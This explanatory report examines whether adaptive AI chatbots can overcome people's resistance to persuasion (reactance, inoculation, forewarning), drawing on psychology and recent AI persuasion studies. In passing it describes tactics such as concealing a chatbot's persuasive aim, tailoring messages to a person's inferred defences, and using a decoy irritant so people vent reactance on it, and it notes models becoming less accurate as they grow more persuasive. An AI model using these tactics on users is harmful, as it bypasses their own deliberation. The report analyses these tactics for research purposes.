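# Can AI persuaders that adapt in conversation overcome reactance and inoculation?

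## What reactance, inoculation and adaptive persuasion mean

Resistance to persuasion is anything people do, deliberately or not, that keeps their attitudes from changing when someone tries to persuade them. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied two forms of it. In reactance, people resist because they feel pressured, while in inoculation they resist because they have already encountered a weak version of the argument against their view and heard it rebutted. Most experiments on either form used a single message that didn't change in response to the listener. Chatbots that run on large language models (programs that generate text in reply to text) write a new message after every reply, so defences that worked against leaflets and speeches may not work against them.

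Suppose a woman opposes a plan to allow denser housing in her neighbourhood, rating her support at 30 out of 100. She gets a 200-word campaign leaflet on how new flats bring down rents. She is worried that the local school is already full, and the leaflet doesn't mention schools, so she throws it away. A week later she opens the campaign's chatbot and types the same objection. The chatbot describes a scheme for funding school places. When she brings up parking, it gives figures on car ownership among people who live in flats. She may still oppose the plan, but the chatbot has answered each objection she raised.

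In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran much the same comparison with UK adults and found that conversation moved opinion 41% to 52% further than a 200-word message. Their participants had no special preparation, and someone who has a defence ready before the chatbot starts is a harder case.

### The vocabulary of resistance

**Reactance** is the motive to restore a freedom that feels threatened, including the freedom to hold an opinion. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory in 1966, and researchers now usually measure reactance as anger and negative thoughts about the message, as Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues explain in *Don’t Tread on Me* (2026). If the chatbot told the woman that she *must* support the plan, and she got angry and held more firmly to her view, that would be reactance.

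**Inoculation** exposes people to a weakened attack on their view, along with a refutation, before they meet the full attack. William McGuire developed the idea in the 1960s by analogy with vaccination. The review *Inoculation theory* (2024) uses the same analogy and says that weak challenges motivate resistance to stronger ones later. If a neighbour went through the rent argument with the woman last month and showed her where it fails, the neighbour has inoculated her. *Technique-based* inoculation teaches people to spot manipulative methods rather than refute particular arguments.

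**Forewarning** means telling people before a message that someone will try to persuade them, or telling them its topic and which side it will take. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed*, separate these two kinds of warning because people who know only that persuasion is coming have no particular position to prepare against. Compton (2021) notes that inoculation messages most often open with an explicit forewarning. A forewarning alone does not include the refutation that inoculation does.

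**Persuasion knowledge** is what people know about persuaders' motives and tactics and use to cope with them. The term comes from *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994). People gain this knowledge from experience, such as sitting through many sales calls, and a forewarning gives them some of it on the spot.

**Counterarguing** means raising objections to a message, silently or aloud, while reading or hearing it. The woman objected silently to the leaflet and in writing to the chatbot.

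These processes overlap. A forewarning can add to persuasion knowledge, which can set off counterarguing, perhaps all within a minute. Reactance can arise more directly. Wood and Quinn describe an account in which a warning of persuasive intent produces resistance without any thought about the topic. This difference matters a good deal for a chatbot, which can answer an objection about schools if the woman types it, but not if she keeps it to herself. Her irritation is a reaction to the attempt to persuade her, not to anything the chatbot has claimed about housing.

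People also resist in ways that involve no arguing. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* (Fransen, Smit and Verlegh, 2015) groups resistance strategies into avoidance, contesting, biased processing and empowerment (roughly, strengthening one's own view). Avoidance takes the least effort, because the woman can close the window. It hardly shows up in experiments that pay people to stay for a minimum number of turns, as most chatbot studies do.

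### Three kinds of persuader

The leaflet is a *fixed message*. A campaign may print one version for renters and another for owners, and each is still fixed, because neither changes when a reader objects. A *responsive persuader* adjusts each message to the person's replies but does not know what defence she has. A *defence-aware persuader* knows or infers the defence and changes its approach because of it. In symbols:

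- Fixed message: *m*
- Responsive persuader: next message = *f*(transcript so far)
- Defence-aware persuader: next message = *g*(transcript so far, defence)

If the campaign learned about the neighbour's rebuttal, a defence-aware chatbot could avoid the subject of rents and open with the school. If the campaign learned that the woman reacts badly to pressure, the chatbot could keep telling her that the choice is hers. The idea is older than chatbots. Valli and Nai (2022) say one reason to study resistance is that a persuader who understands how someone resists can pick the tactic that neutralises that resistance.

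Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, give a clear example of a persuader that is only responsive. They showed some UK adults the instructions a campaign chatbot was following, including the instruction to hide its goal. The chatbot's server never received a record of who had seen this disclosure, so the bot "could not adapt to it".

A defence can still show in the transcript. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told some Americans that ChatGPT was biased against their party. Those who got the strongest warning then wrote and argued more than people who got none. A capable model might infer a defence from signs like these without being told about it.

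Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, turned that inference into a training task. Their persuader talks to a person simulated by a second language model, who has one of four hidden kinds of resistance: entrenched belief, a threat to identity, dislike of pressure, or ambivalence. Each calls for a different approach. The persuader sees only the dialogue, so it chooses its messages from the same information as a responsive persuader. It becomes defence-aware only if it works out the resistance along the way, which is hard to establish from its messages. The two types of persuader are therefore easy to distinguish when one is given a description of the defence, but not when it has to guess. The researchers also wrote the rules by which the simulated people resist, and real people may be harder to read.

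### How researchers measure a shift, and a defence

An attitude shift is the change in a person's agreement with a statement, usually measured in points on a 0–100 scale. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) compares a 10-point shift to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and walking out lukewarm about it, still preferring wine.

The simplest measure of persuasion compares each person's answer before and after the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues mostly used a stricter one: the average final answer of people who had the conversation, minus that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, caution that their own before-to-after figures are not clean estimates of persuasion, because their chatbot argued against whatever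 position a participant started from (or for a randomly chosen side if they started near the middle). People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time even without persuasion, and in this design that drift is in the direction the chatbot argued for. Comparing warned and unwarned people avoids this problem, because random assignment spreads the drift evenly across both groups.

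An experiment measures an effect relative to what its control group did. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which the control group flipped through static information cards that favoured one option. These experiments therefore measure what a chat adds to a fixed, one-sided message. In studies of defences, the control group usually talks to the same chatbot with no defence.

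The effect size *d* puts results from different scales into a common unit. It is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found a gap of 6.8 points between people who saw the disclosure and people who saw nothing, or *d* = 0.25, which implies a standard deviation of about 27 points. Older work often reports *r*, a correlation between −1 and 1. Wood and Quinn cite an earlier synthesis of 12 forewarning studies in which warned people were less persuaded, with an average *r* of .18. For two groups of equal size, *d* = 2*r*/√(1 − *r*²), so an *r* of .18 is equivalent to a *d* of about 0.37.

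None of these figures gives the share of the persuasion that a defence stops. The *protection rate* does:

protection rate = 1 − (shift with the defence ÷ shift without it)

If a chatbot moves unprepared people by 10 points and prepared people by 6, the protection rate is 1 − 6/10, or 40%. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the before-to-after shift fell from 12.6 points to 6.3 with the disclosure, a protection rate of 50%. Orchinik and Rand calculate the same quantity by dividing the effect of a warning by the change in the control group, because the size of that change varied so much from issue to issue.

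If drift accounted for 2 points of the shift in each invented group, the true shifts were 8 and 4 points, and the defence stopped 50% of the persuasion instead of 40%. When the undefended shift is only a point or two, ordinary noise can change the rate greatly. The rate can also exceed 100%. If the prepared group ended up 2 points further from the persuader's position than it began, the rate would be 120%.

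### What it would mean to defeat a defence

A defence may never be triggered. If the chatbot stays polite and keeps offering the woman a choice, she has nothing to react against, and if it never mentions rents, she has no occasion to use the rebuttal she rehearsed. A defence may also be triggered without helping, if she gets angry or types one objection after another but her opinion still shifts as much as an unprepared person's would. Finally, the defence may help, but less than it did against a fixed message.

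Researchers have to measure resistance as well as attitudes to tell whether a defence was never triggered or was triggered and failed. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured both. People who saw the chatbot's instructions reported more counterarguing and more persuasion knowledge, while their anger stayed near the bottom of the scale. Some defence was triggered and seems to have helped, but with so little anger it does not look much like reactance. The experiment cannot show that counterarguing protected people, because participants answered the questions about counterarguing and anger after the attitude question.

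Whether a defence has weakened depends on a comparison between persuaders. These figures are invented:

| Persuader | Shift without defence | Shift with defence | Points removed | Protection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed message | 6 | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| Responsive | 10 | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| Defence-aware | 10 | 8 | 2 | 20% |

The defence has a lower protection rate against the responsive chatbot than against the leaflet, although it removes more points of shift (4 instead of 3). A prepared person still moves twice as far with the chatbot. The protection rate is the better guide to whether the defence has weakened, because a stronger persuader gives any defence a larger shift to reduce. The remaining shift is more useful to someone who cares mainly about where opinions end up.

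Testing just the top two rows requires an experiment with four groups, and each study above included only some of those groups. Hackenburg and colleagues compared a fixed message with a conversation but gave no participants a defence. Orchinik and Rand, DiGiuseppe and Robison, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr all tested a defence against a chatbot, but without a fixed message for comparison. Comparing protection rates across studies like these also means comparing different issues, participants and chatbots.

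### Reasons, manipulation and true information

Persuasion is not inherently harmful. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish *rational persuasion*, which offers facts and sound reasons and lets the person weigh them, from *manipulation*, which bypasses the person's capacity to reason by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. They build on *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), which made the same distinction for AI systems. They argue that manipulation is always harmful as a process, even when it fails, because it disrespects the person's own deliberation. Whether its outcome is also harmful depends on whether the person changes her mind or behaviour, and whether that change goes against her interests.

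In practice, harmful manipulation is hard to tell from legitimate influence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that researchers disagree about how to distinguish them, and persuasive chatbots provide many borderline cases. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot argued with facts and evidence, as a rational persuader should, but it was instructed to conceal its purpose. One model in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to rely on information. A person could in principle inspect and reject those claims, but hardly anyone will check 25 of them during a chat, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

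Defences can also weaken honest persuasion. People can react against pressure even when it comes from a doctor. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a study in which a message calling COVID-19 vaccination mandatory provoked more reactance than one calling it voluntary, among people already prone to reactance. DiGiuseppe and Robison instructed ChatGPT to be truthful and to argue for the consensus among economists with people who held a misconception about, for example, rent control or trade deficits. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a 0–4 scale. With the strongest warning of partisan bias, it fell by 0.86. The warning therefore helped preserve the misconception, with a protection rate of 28%.

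Orchinik and Rand therefore want warnings that make people more discerning, not more sceptical of everything. A protection rate from a single experiment doesn't show which effect a warning has. Two warnings might each prevent 40% of the shift caused by a misleading chatbot, but one might let accurate corrections through while the other also blocks 40% of those.

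## How reactance arises and what sets it off

Brehm's 1966 theory describes reactance in four steps. A person believes she has a certain freedom, something threatens it, the threat motivates her to get it back, and she acts on that motive. In the housing example, the freedom is making up her own mind about the plan. The chatbot threatens it by writing that she has no good reason left to oppose the plan. She feels pushed, gets annoyed, and types that she will vote against the plan whatever the chatbot says.

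### From freedom to restoration

In reactance theory, a freedom is a belief about what one may do, think or feel. According to Reynolds-Tylus (2019), in *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication*, people have a freedom only if they know about it and feel able to use it. If someone never imagined having a say in local planning, a chatbot can't threaten that freedom. Fransen and colleagues list three freedoms that persuasion can threaten: to hold an attitude, to change it, and to avoid committing to any position. A chatbot can easily threaten the last of these. If it asks after every reply whether a person supports the plan yet, it presses someone who would rather not decide, even if it never tells them what to think.

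A threat is anything that makes a freedom harder to use. Even a favour can be a threat, since people may feel pressed to return it. According to *When Visual Communication Backfires*, the threat that most interests communication researchers is attempted persuasion itself.

The strength of reactance depends mainly on how important the freedom is and how severe the threat is. Brehm also expected more reactance when a threat covers a larger share of a person's freedoms, or when nothing else would meet the same need, but Rosenberg and colleagues found little research on either idea. A person's state of mind also affects reactance. When Rosenberg and Siegel (2021) compared controlling and supportive messages, people who felt safe and certain beforehand reacted most strongly to the controlling one. Among people who felt uncertain, the two messages provoked similar reactance.

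Some people are also more prone to reactance than others. Psychologists call this lasting tendency *trait reactance* and often measure it with the Hong Psychological Reactance Scale, a questionnaire with items such as "I find contradicting others stimulating". Critics suspect that such scales measure little more than general feeling. Still, the trait seems to matter in therapy. *Adapting psychotherapy to patient reactance level*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of separate studies) covering 1,208 patients, found that highly reactant patients did better with less directive treatment, a large effect (*d* = 0.79).

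The most direct way to restore a freedom is to do the opposite of what the message asks, which researchers call a boomerang effect. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of American college students who drank more after the drinking age rose from 18 to 21 and made them underage. People can also restore a freedom indirectly, by liking the forbidden option more, encouraging others to choose it, or disparaging whoever made the threat. The woman might tell her friends that the chatbot is a mouthpiece for developers while her rating of the plan rises by five points.

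People who try to restore a freedom and fail may eventually stop feeling reactance and accept the loss. So someone who is calm at the end of a long conversation may never have felt threatened, or may have given up.

### Measuring the response

For decades researchers had no measure of reactance itself, so they inferred it from its supposed effects, such as a message that backfired. Brehm and his co-author wrote in 1981 that nobody could measure it directly. Reynolds-Tylus complains that citing reactance whenever an appeal failed became too common. Used that way, the theory could not predict which appeals would fail, because any failure could be attributed to reactance afterward.

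In 2005 Dillard and Shen showed that people could report reactance in a questionnaire. They ran two parallel experiments, one with messages promoting flossing and the other with messages urging students to drink less, and varied how strongly the messages threatened the reader's freedom. They compared four accounts of how the threat affects attitudes. Reactance might consist of counterarguing alone, anger alone, both with separate effects on attitudes, or both so intertwined that their effects cannot be separated.

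The intertwined account fitted the data best on both topics, and anger and negative thoughts contributed about equally. The combined measure also *fully mediated* the threat's effect, meaning the threat had no detectable effect on attitudes or intentions beyond what the measure accounted for.

Dillard and Shen scored anger by asking people how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated the message made them, each from 0 to 4. They scored negative thoughts by asking people to write down whatever had gone through their minds while reading. Coders split these notes into single thoughts, took out feelings and anything irrelevant, and counted the negative thoughts that remained. Many later researchers have replaced this slow procedure with ratings. In *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, for example, viewers rated whether their thoughts were mostly unfavourable,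 negative or bad. Ratings take much less work, but they don't record what people objected to.

Rains and Turner (2007) tested a fifth account, in which anger comes first and leads to counterarguing, and the intertwined account still did better. Rains (2013) pooled 20 studies with 4,942 participants and reached the same conclusion.

Bad grammar or an ugly font can also cause anger and negative thoughts, so these reactions alone don't prove reactance. Researchers therefore also ask whether people felt their freedom was threatened, using statements such as "The message tried to make a decision for me", and check that this feeling precedes the anger and negative thoughts. Zhou, Li and Dillard (2025), in *Pushing Reactance Theory*, compared that order with the logical alternatives in an experiment with 955 people and found strong support for it.

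The check is especially useful with a chatbot. If the woman disputes its figures on rents, a coder would record negative thoughts, though she may simply think the figures are wrong. It is unclear whether answering her objection would also calm her if she were angry, because the intertwined account describes what people report after a message, when nobody has replied to them. Heart-rate studies that Rosenberg and colleagues review suggest that part of reactance is immediate and physical and that the thinking comes more slowly, so in a conversation one part could change without the other.

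### What forceful wording costs a persuader

In *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), Li and Shi of Hong Kong Baptist University pooled 146 effect sizes from 33 studies. Language that posed a stronger threat to people's freedom produced more reactance (*r* = .20), anger (*r* = .21) and negative thoughts (*r* = .17). People who felt angrier (*r* = −.23) or had more negative thoughts (*r* = −.18) were less persuaded.

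Multiplying the two links in each chain gives a rough size for the damage that forceful wording does through reactance:

- through anger: .21 × (−.23) ≈ −.05
- through negative thoughts: .17 × (−.18) ≈ −.03

Adding the figures for anger and negative thoughts would count some of the damage twice, because angry people also tend to have negative thoughts. If the two correlated at .5 (an invented figure), the total would be about −.05. It would reach −.08 only if they were uncorrelated.

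A correlation of −.05 equals a *d* of about −0.10. With a standard deviation of 27 points, as in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, that is a little under 3 points on a 0–100 scale. Their undisclosed chatbot moved people 12.6 points from before to after. An average persuader that switched from forceful to mild wording would therefore gain a little, and one that was already polite would gain nothing.

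The calculation assumes that anger itself affects persuasion, but the experiments randomize only the wording, not the anger. People who already disliked the advice are more likely both to get angry and to reject it, so the true effect of anger may be smaller than estimated. Imperfect questionnaires could instead make the effect look too small, because they weaken the measured links. The calculation also omits any effects of forceful wording other than reactance, such as making a recommendation clearer. Finally, it assumes that the two averages apply to the same people. Multiplying them understates the damage if the people most angered by commands are also those whose opinions anger affects most.

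A second meta-analysis, *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025), pooled 35 health studies with 10,658 participants and also found a weak link between reactance and persuasion. Petrova (2026), in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, reports that higher reactance was consistently but not strongly associated with less persuasion, and that results varied widely between experiments. Some audiences and messages must therefore produce results far from the average. A persuader that could tell which people were about to show reactance would gain more than 3 points with them.

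### Manner and aim

A persuader can set off reactance by how it words and paces its messages, or by what the person believes it is trying to do.

Commanding language is the best-studied way that a persuader's manner triggers reactance. To classify language as threatening, Ma and colleagues looked for imperatives such as "must", absolute claims, exclamation marks and explicit statements that the reader has no choice. The number of these features in a message did not predict how strongly people reacted. Li and Shi found almost no difference in reactance (*r* = −.02) between messages about the benefits of following advice and messages about the harms of ignoring it.

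The same command can provoke more reactance in some contexts than in others. Hong Kong Baptist University's *Ditch the directives* reports that people showed more reactance to text than to richer formats such as video, and more when the advice concerned something they do repeatedly. Most chatbots work in text, and many people ask them about everyday habits.

Researchers have seldom tested blame separately from force. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a comparison of two anti-drug advertisements shown to adolescents. One said "Only complete idiots would do drugs", and the other reminded them that their health and body were their own. The milder one left them less inclined to use cannabis. But the first advertisement is both insulting to drug users and forceful, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of blame from that of force.

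Reactance can carry over from one message to the next. Siegel and Rosenberg (2025) describe a *reactive spiral*, in which a first threat leaves people angry and more sensitive to a second, provided the anger hasn't faded in between. In a chat, the next message usually arrives within seconds, so one bossy reply could undermine a courteous one later. An earlier message can also reduce resistance. Schumpe and colleagues (2020) found that an irritating message on another topic could act as a decoy when it came first, with people venting their reactance on it and resisting the real message less. A chatbot could exploit this by giving people something harmless to be annoyed about before it brought up housing.

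A persuader's aim can provoke reactance even when its manner is mild. Rosenberg and colleagues report that people tend to oppose a position more when they see a strong intent to persuade behind it. In a 1962 experiment by Walster and Festinger, smokers heard a speaker play down the link between smoking and lung cancer. They agreed more if they thought the speaker didn't know they were listening, and so could hardly be trying to change their minds.

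Indirect wording doesn't always hide an aim. Zhou and colleagues studied people who had been asked for advice. When these advisers thought the person asking could have controlled the problem, indirect requests made them feel a greater threat to their freedom, and the resulting reactance made their advice worse.

The average *r* of .18 for forewarning, from the synthesis that Wood and Quinn cite, is more than three times the size of the −.05 calculated above. This comparison overstates the effect of reactance, because a warning can also lead people to counterargue for reasons unrelated to freedom. Still, it suggests that persuaders lose more influence when people know their aim than when their tone is brusque.

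### Tests of a softer manner

The simplest way to soften a request is to remind the person that they can refuse. In the "but you are free" technique, the requester adds that the other person is free to accept or decline. *Free to Say No* (2019) reports two field experiments on a university campus in which researchers asked people to fill in a survey or lend a stranger their phone. Wording that evoked freedom raised compliance in both experiments.

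The wider evidence is less convincing. Fillon, Souchet and colleagues (2023), in *The Effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique*, pooled 52 experiments with 19,528 people and found a medium average effect (*g* = 0.44, on a scale similar to *d*). They judged only seven studies to be at low risk of bias, and in those the effect fell to 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.40. That range includes both no effect and an effect nearly as large as the original average. The technique also worked better face to face than through other channels, so it may work less well for chatbots. Lending a stranger a phone is also compliance with a request, which needn't involve a change of opinion.

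A *restoration postscript* reminds readers at the end of a persuasive message that they are free to choose, with a line such as "The choice is yours. You are free to decide for yourself." Miller and colleagues (2007) found that a postscript made a message about exercise feel less threatening to students. In a later study of recycling messages by Bessarabova and colleagues, a postscript helped after a forceful message but not after a mild one. Quick and colleagues (2015) found no benefit in radio advertisements for organ donation, although their postscripts had fewer than ten words and the earlier ones had more than 50. Rosenberg and colleagues caution that a postscript after mild language can backfire. This may be because readers who felt no pressure start to wonder why someone is reassuring them.

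Offering options has done better in the few experiments that tried it. In Shen (2015), people given two recommended ways to protect against skin cancer felt less threatened and showed less reactance than people given one. Reynolds-Tylus and colleagues (2019) had a similar result when they let people choose among five ways to save energy or water instead of telling them to do all five. A housing chatbot could similarly ask people which of several versions of the plan they dislike least, though every version would still involve denser housing.

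Stories work partly by concealing the aim to persuade. Moyer-Gusé and Nabi (2010) showed students either a television drama or a non-narrative programme about an unplanned teenage pregnancy. Students who watched the drama saw less intent to persuade them. Those who saw more intent felt more reactance, and those who felt more reactance had weaker intentions to have safer sex, both straight afterwards and two weeks later. Ratcliff and Sun, in *Overcoming resistance through narratives*, pooled 15 effect sizes from nine experiments and found that stories led to somewhat less counterarguing than other messages (*r* = −.13). If someone already knows why a chatbot is telling her about a nurse who can't find a flat, the story loses part of that advantage.

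Persuaders have also tried inoculating people against reactance. Inoculation usually helps people resist a message, but here the warning is meant to help the message persuade them. Before a health message, readers learn that the wording may make them feel bossed about, but that the advice is sound. Richards and Banas (2015) found that such a warning reduced both the sense of threat and reactance. Two follow-up experiments by Richards and colleagues (2017) had mixed results. In the first, with 181 people, a long warning that played up the coming irritation increased reactance to a message about responsible drinking. In the second, with 159 people, a brief warning reduced reactance to a fairly mild message about soft drinks but not to a more forceful one, where a persuader would have more need of it.

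### An experiment with a blunt chatbot

In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) tested three styles of chatbot advice on 158 Americans. Each participant role-played two scenarios. In one, someone with high blood pressure has decided to eat a fast-food meal despite medical advice. Participants told the chatbot what they intended to do, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a reply of one or two sentences to talk them out of it.

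The *direct* chatbot gave orders, such as "You should not buy a new larger television." The *polite* one made suggestions and sometimes said that it respected the person's choice. The third used *verbal leakage*, letting disapproval slip out as if by accident and then correcting itself, as in "Oh, you're going for something that might not... uh, support a balanced lifestyle."

| | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
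|---|---|---|---|
| Anger (1–7) | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom (1–7) | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Persuasiveness (1–7) | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Replies describing no effect on intention | 52% | 27% | 40% |
| Replies describing a change of plan | 11% | 33% | 22% |

The polite chatbot did best on every measure. The direct one produced some typical reactance. One participant said it "made me want to watch TV just to spite the algorithm". Others called the polite chatbot bland, and a few wanted it to be firmer. The chatbot that let its disapproval slip struck some people as funny and human, but it made participants about as angry as the direct one. Ending each message with a gentle suggestion did not undo this effect. People may have minded having their plans judged or glimpsing the chatbot's real goal, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

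A chatbot's manner can also reveal that it is trying to persuade. Several people who got direct replies said the chatbot had "an agenda", and one felt that it had made up its mind before the conversation started. All three chatbots had instructions to steer people towards the recommended behaviour, but the direct one made this obvious.

There are reasons to be cautious about the size of these differences. Participants defended plans the researchers had assigned, and people may care more about their own plans. The polite sample replies often give a reason, such as health, while the direct ones mostly just give instructions, so the reasons may account for some of the gain in persuasiveness. The significance test on intentions treats each person's two answers as if they came from different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Anger was low even with the direct chatbot,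 at 2.45 on a scale that runs to 7. Each chatbot gave advice only once, so the experiment didn't test whether it could recover after annoying someone.

### What this predicts for a persuader that adapts

A responsive persuader should be able to avoid most of these triggers. It can leave out commands and blame, offer options, and stop pressing when someone's replies turn curt. It can do this without knowing what defence the person has, because a mild manner rarely has a downside. Counsellors have long worked in a similar way with reluctant clients. Reactance to a persuader's manner should therefore protect people less from a chatbot than from a badly worded leaflet, which can't adjust when it annoys its readers.

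Reactance is harder to avoid when the woman knows that a campaign built the chatbot to win her over. The threat to her freedom is then there before the first message, and courtesy can't remove it. A reminder that the choice is hers may even look like part of the pitch. This reactance may be weak, since the people who saw the instructions in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment reported little anger. But any protection it gives should be about as strong against a chatbot that adapts as against a leaflet, unless the chatbot can hide its aim or make her forget it.

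## What human persuaders gain by adjusting to resistance

Counsellors and political canvassers adjusted to reluctant listeners long before chatbots did. Researchers have recorded many of their conversations and, in some experiments, controlled how the persuader behaved. A softer, more attentive style usually makes people argue less, but whether it changes what they believe or do is much less certain.

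### Resistance that rises and falls with the therapist

In parent training, therapists teach parents how to handle a difficult child, and parents often resist the lessons. Patterson and Forgatch (1985), in *Therapist Behavior as a Determinant for Client Noncompliance*, coded videotaped therapy sessions moment by moment. Clients were more likely to be uncooperative just after the therapist taught or confronted them, and less likely to be after the therapist supported them or helped the conversation along.

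The same pattern would appear if therapists tended to confront people who were already being difficult. In a second study, the therapists therefore changed their behaviour on purpose, using an ABAB design. Each therapist worked normally for a while (A), then taught and confronted more (B), then repeated both phases with the same client. Resistance rose in both B phases, which the client's personality can't explain. Miller and Rose, in *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing*, describe it as going up and down in steps as the therapists switched styles.

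Patterson and Forgatch called this a paradox, because such a therapist's job is to teach. A campaign chatbot has much the same problem, since it can hardly persuade the woman to support denser housing without telling her anything.

Patterson and Chamberlain (1994), in *A functional analysis of resistance during parent training therapy*, reviewed work on the treatment of 70 children and reported that parents' resistance changed how their therapists behaved. A human who hears an objection after every explanation may start explaining less or lose patience. A chatbot doesn't get discouraged, which may be an advantage in a long argument.

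### One checkup in two styles

These studies measured cooperation during the session, not lasting change. Miller, Benefield and Tonigan (1993) followed people for a year in *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking*. They randomly assigned 42 problem drinkers to a confrontational version of a two-session checkup, a client-centred version or a waiting list. The checkup included feedback on how each person's results compared with the norm. In the confrontational version, counsellors argued that the client needed to change and challenged resistance. In the client-centred version, they listened, reflected back what they heard and drew out the client's own worries. The same counsellors delivered both versions, so differences in skill between counsellors can't explain the results.

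Clients in the client-centred version voiced about half as much resistance as clients in the other version and spoke about twice as much in favour of changing, but the two versions did not differ in their overall effect on drinking. Across the trial, drinking fell by 57% within six weeks and was still down at one year.

The trial was too small to settle the question. If the three groups were equal, each had 14 people, and a comparison of that size will usually miss any difference smaller than about one standard deviation. The more a counsellor confronted a client, the more that client drank a year later (*r* = .65). But the researchers randomized the counselling style, not the number of confrontations, so counsellors may have confronted the heaviest drinkers most. The correlation is also more likely to be a fluke because it was picked out from all the behaviours coded.

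### Rolling with resistance

The client-centred style in that trial was an early form of *motivational interviewing*, a counselling method that Miller first described in 1983. In an earlier study, nine counsellors had all given the same behavioural treatment for drinking. Their supervisors ranked them by how much empathy they showed, and the rankings predicted clients' drinking six months later (*r* = .82) far better than the choice of treatment did. Nine counsellors is a very small sample, and counsellors may find it easier to show empathy to clients who are doing well, but the finding led Miller to work out what the empathic counsellors were doing.

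In motivational interviewing, the counsellor tries to get the client to voice the arguments for change. Practitioners call such statements *change talk*, and statements in favour of not changing *sustain talk*. Arguing against sustain talk tends to produce more of it, because the client then has to defend the status quo, so the counsellor "rolls with" the resistance instead of arguing. If a man says he drinks no more than his friends do, a confrontational counsellor would point to his liver test, while one who rolls with the resistance might say that his drinking seems normal to him and then ask what made him come in.

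Magill, Apodaca and colleagues (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process*, checked whether the method works in the way its inventors proposed. They pooled 36 studies with 3,025 participants. Counsellors who used more of the recommended skills heard more change talk (*r* = .55), but they also heard more sustain talk (*r* = .40). Part of both figures may simply reflect longer sessions, which contain more of everything. When the researchers used proportions instead of counts, the links were weak:

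- a higher share of recommended behaviour went with a higher share of change talk (*r* = .11)
- a higher share of change talk went with less of the risky behaviour later (*r* = −.16)

Multiplying them gives about −.02, less than half the −.05 estimated earlier for the effect of forceful wording on persuasion through anger. Both estimates assume that each link is causal. Sustain talk on its own predicted worse outcomes (*r* = .19), while the amount of change talk did not reliably predict outcomes. This may mean that persuaders should avoid provoking objections, or only that people who don't intend to change say so.

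The effects in the outcome trials are similarly modest. Cochrane's *Does motivational interviewing help people reduce their use of alcohol*, a 2023 review that also covers other drugs, includes 93 trials and 22,776 people. The figures below are differences measured in standard deviations, and positive ones favour motivational interviewing.

| Compared with | Straight after | Short term | Medium term | Long term |
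|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Assessment and feedback | – | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Usual treatment | −0.14 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Another active treatment | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Motivational interviewing works better than no treatment, at least for a while, but has little or no advantage over other treatments. Usual treatment in these trials included advice to stop and educational materials, which is close to a fixed message. The reviewers rated most of this evidence as low or very low certainty and judged 69 of the 93 trials to be at high risk of bias.

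Average results can obscure large effects of style on some people, such as the highly reactant patients who did better with less directive therapy. Few modern treatments are confrontational, so the trials also rarely compare rolling with resistance to fighting it, and mostly show that one courteous approach does about as well as another.

### Softening at the right moment

Responsive counsellors adjust their approach when a client resists, rather than being gentle throughout. *Responsive Management of Early Resistance in Cognitive–Behavioral Therapy for Generalized Anxiety Disorder* (Aviram, Westra and colleagues, 2016) studied 30 people with severe anxiety who were receiving cognitive behavioural therapy, a fairly directive treatment. The researchers picked out moments when a client disagreed with the therapist's direction and rated how far the therapist responded in the style of motivational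 interviewing. Clients whose therapists did this more had less worry after treatment and resisted less later on. Using the same style at randomly chosen moments predicted neither outcome.

This is some of the most direct evidence for adapting turn by turn, because a fixed script can't time supportive replies to the moments when a client disagrees. But it is only a correlation in 30 people, and clients who were easier to treat may have disagreed in ways that made a supportive reply easier.

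*Uncovering Trainable Therapist Effects* (Coyne, Muir and colleagues, 2018) describes a randomized trial with 85 patients. Half received standard cognitive behavioural therapy. The other half had therapists trained to switch to motivational interviewing when resistance appeared and switch back once it had passed. The groups did equally well by the end of treatment, but the second group's worry fell further over the next 12 months. That group also had up to four preparatory sessions of motivational interviewing, which may explain part of the difference.

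Training also seems to have made the therapists' results more alike. Differences between therapists accounted for about 7% of the variation in how much worry fell in the standard group, but well under 1% in the group that used the rule. Because trainees can learn the rule, a developer could also write it into a chatbot's instructions, and fatigue would not stop the chatbot from following it.

### Adding reasons or removing objections

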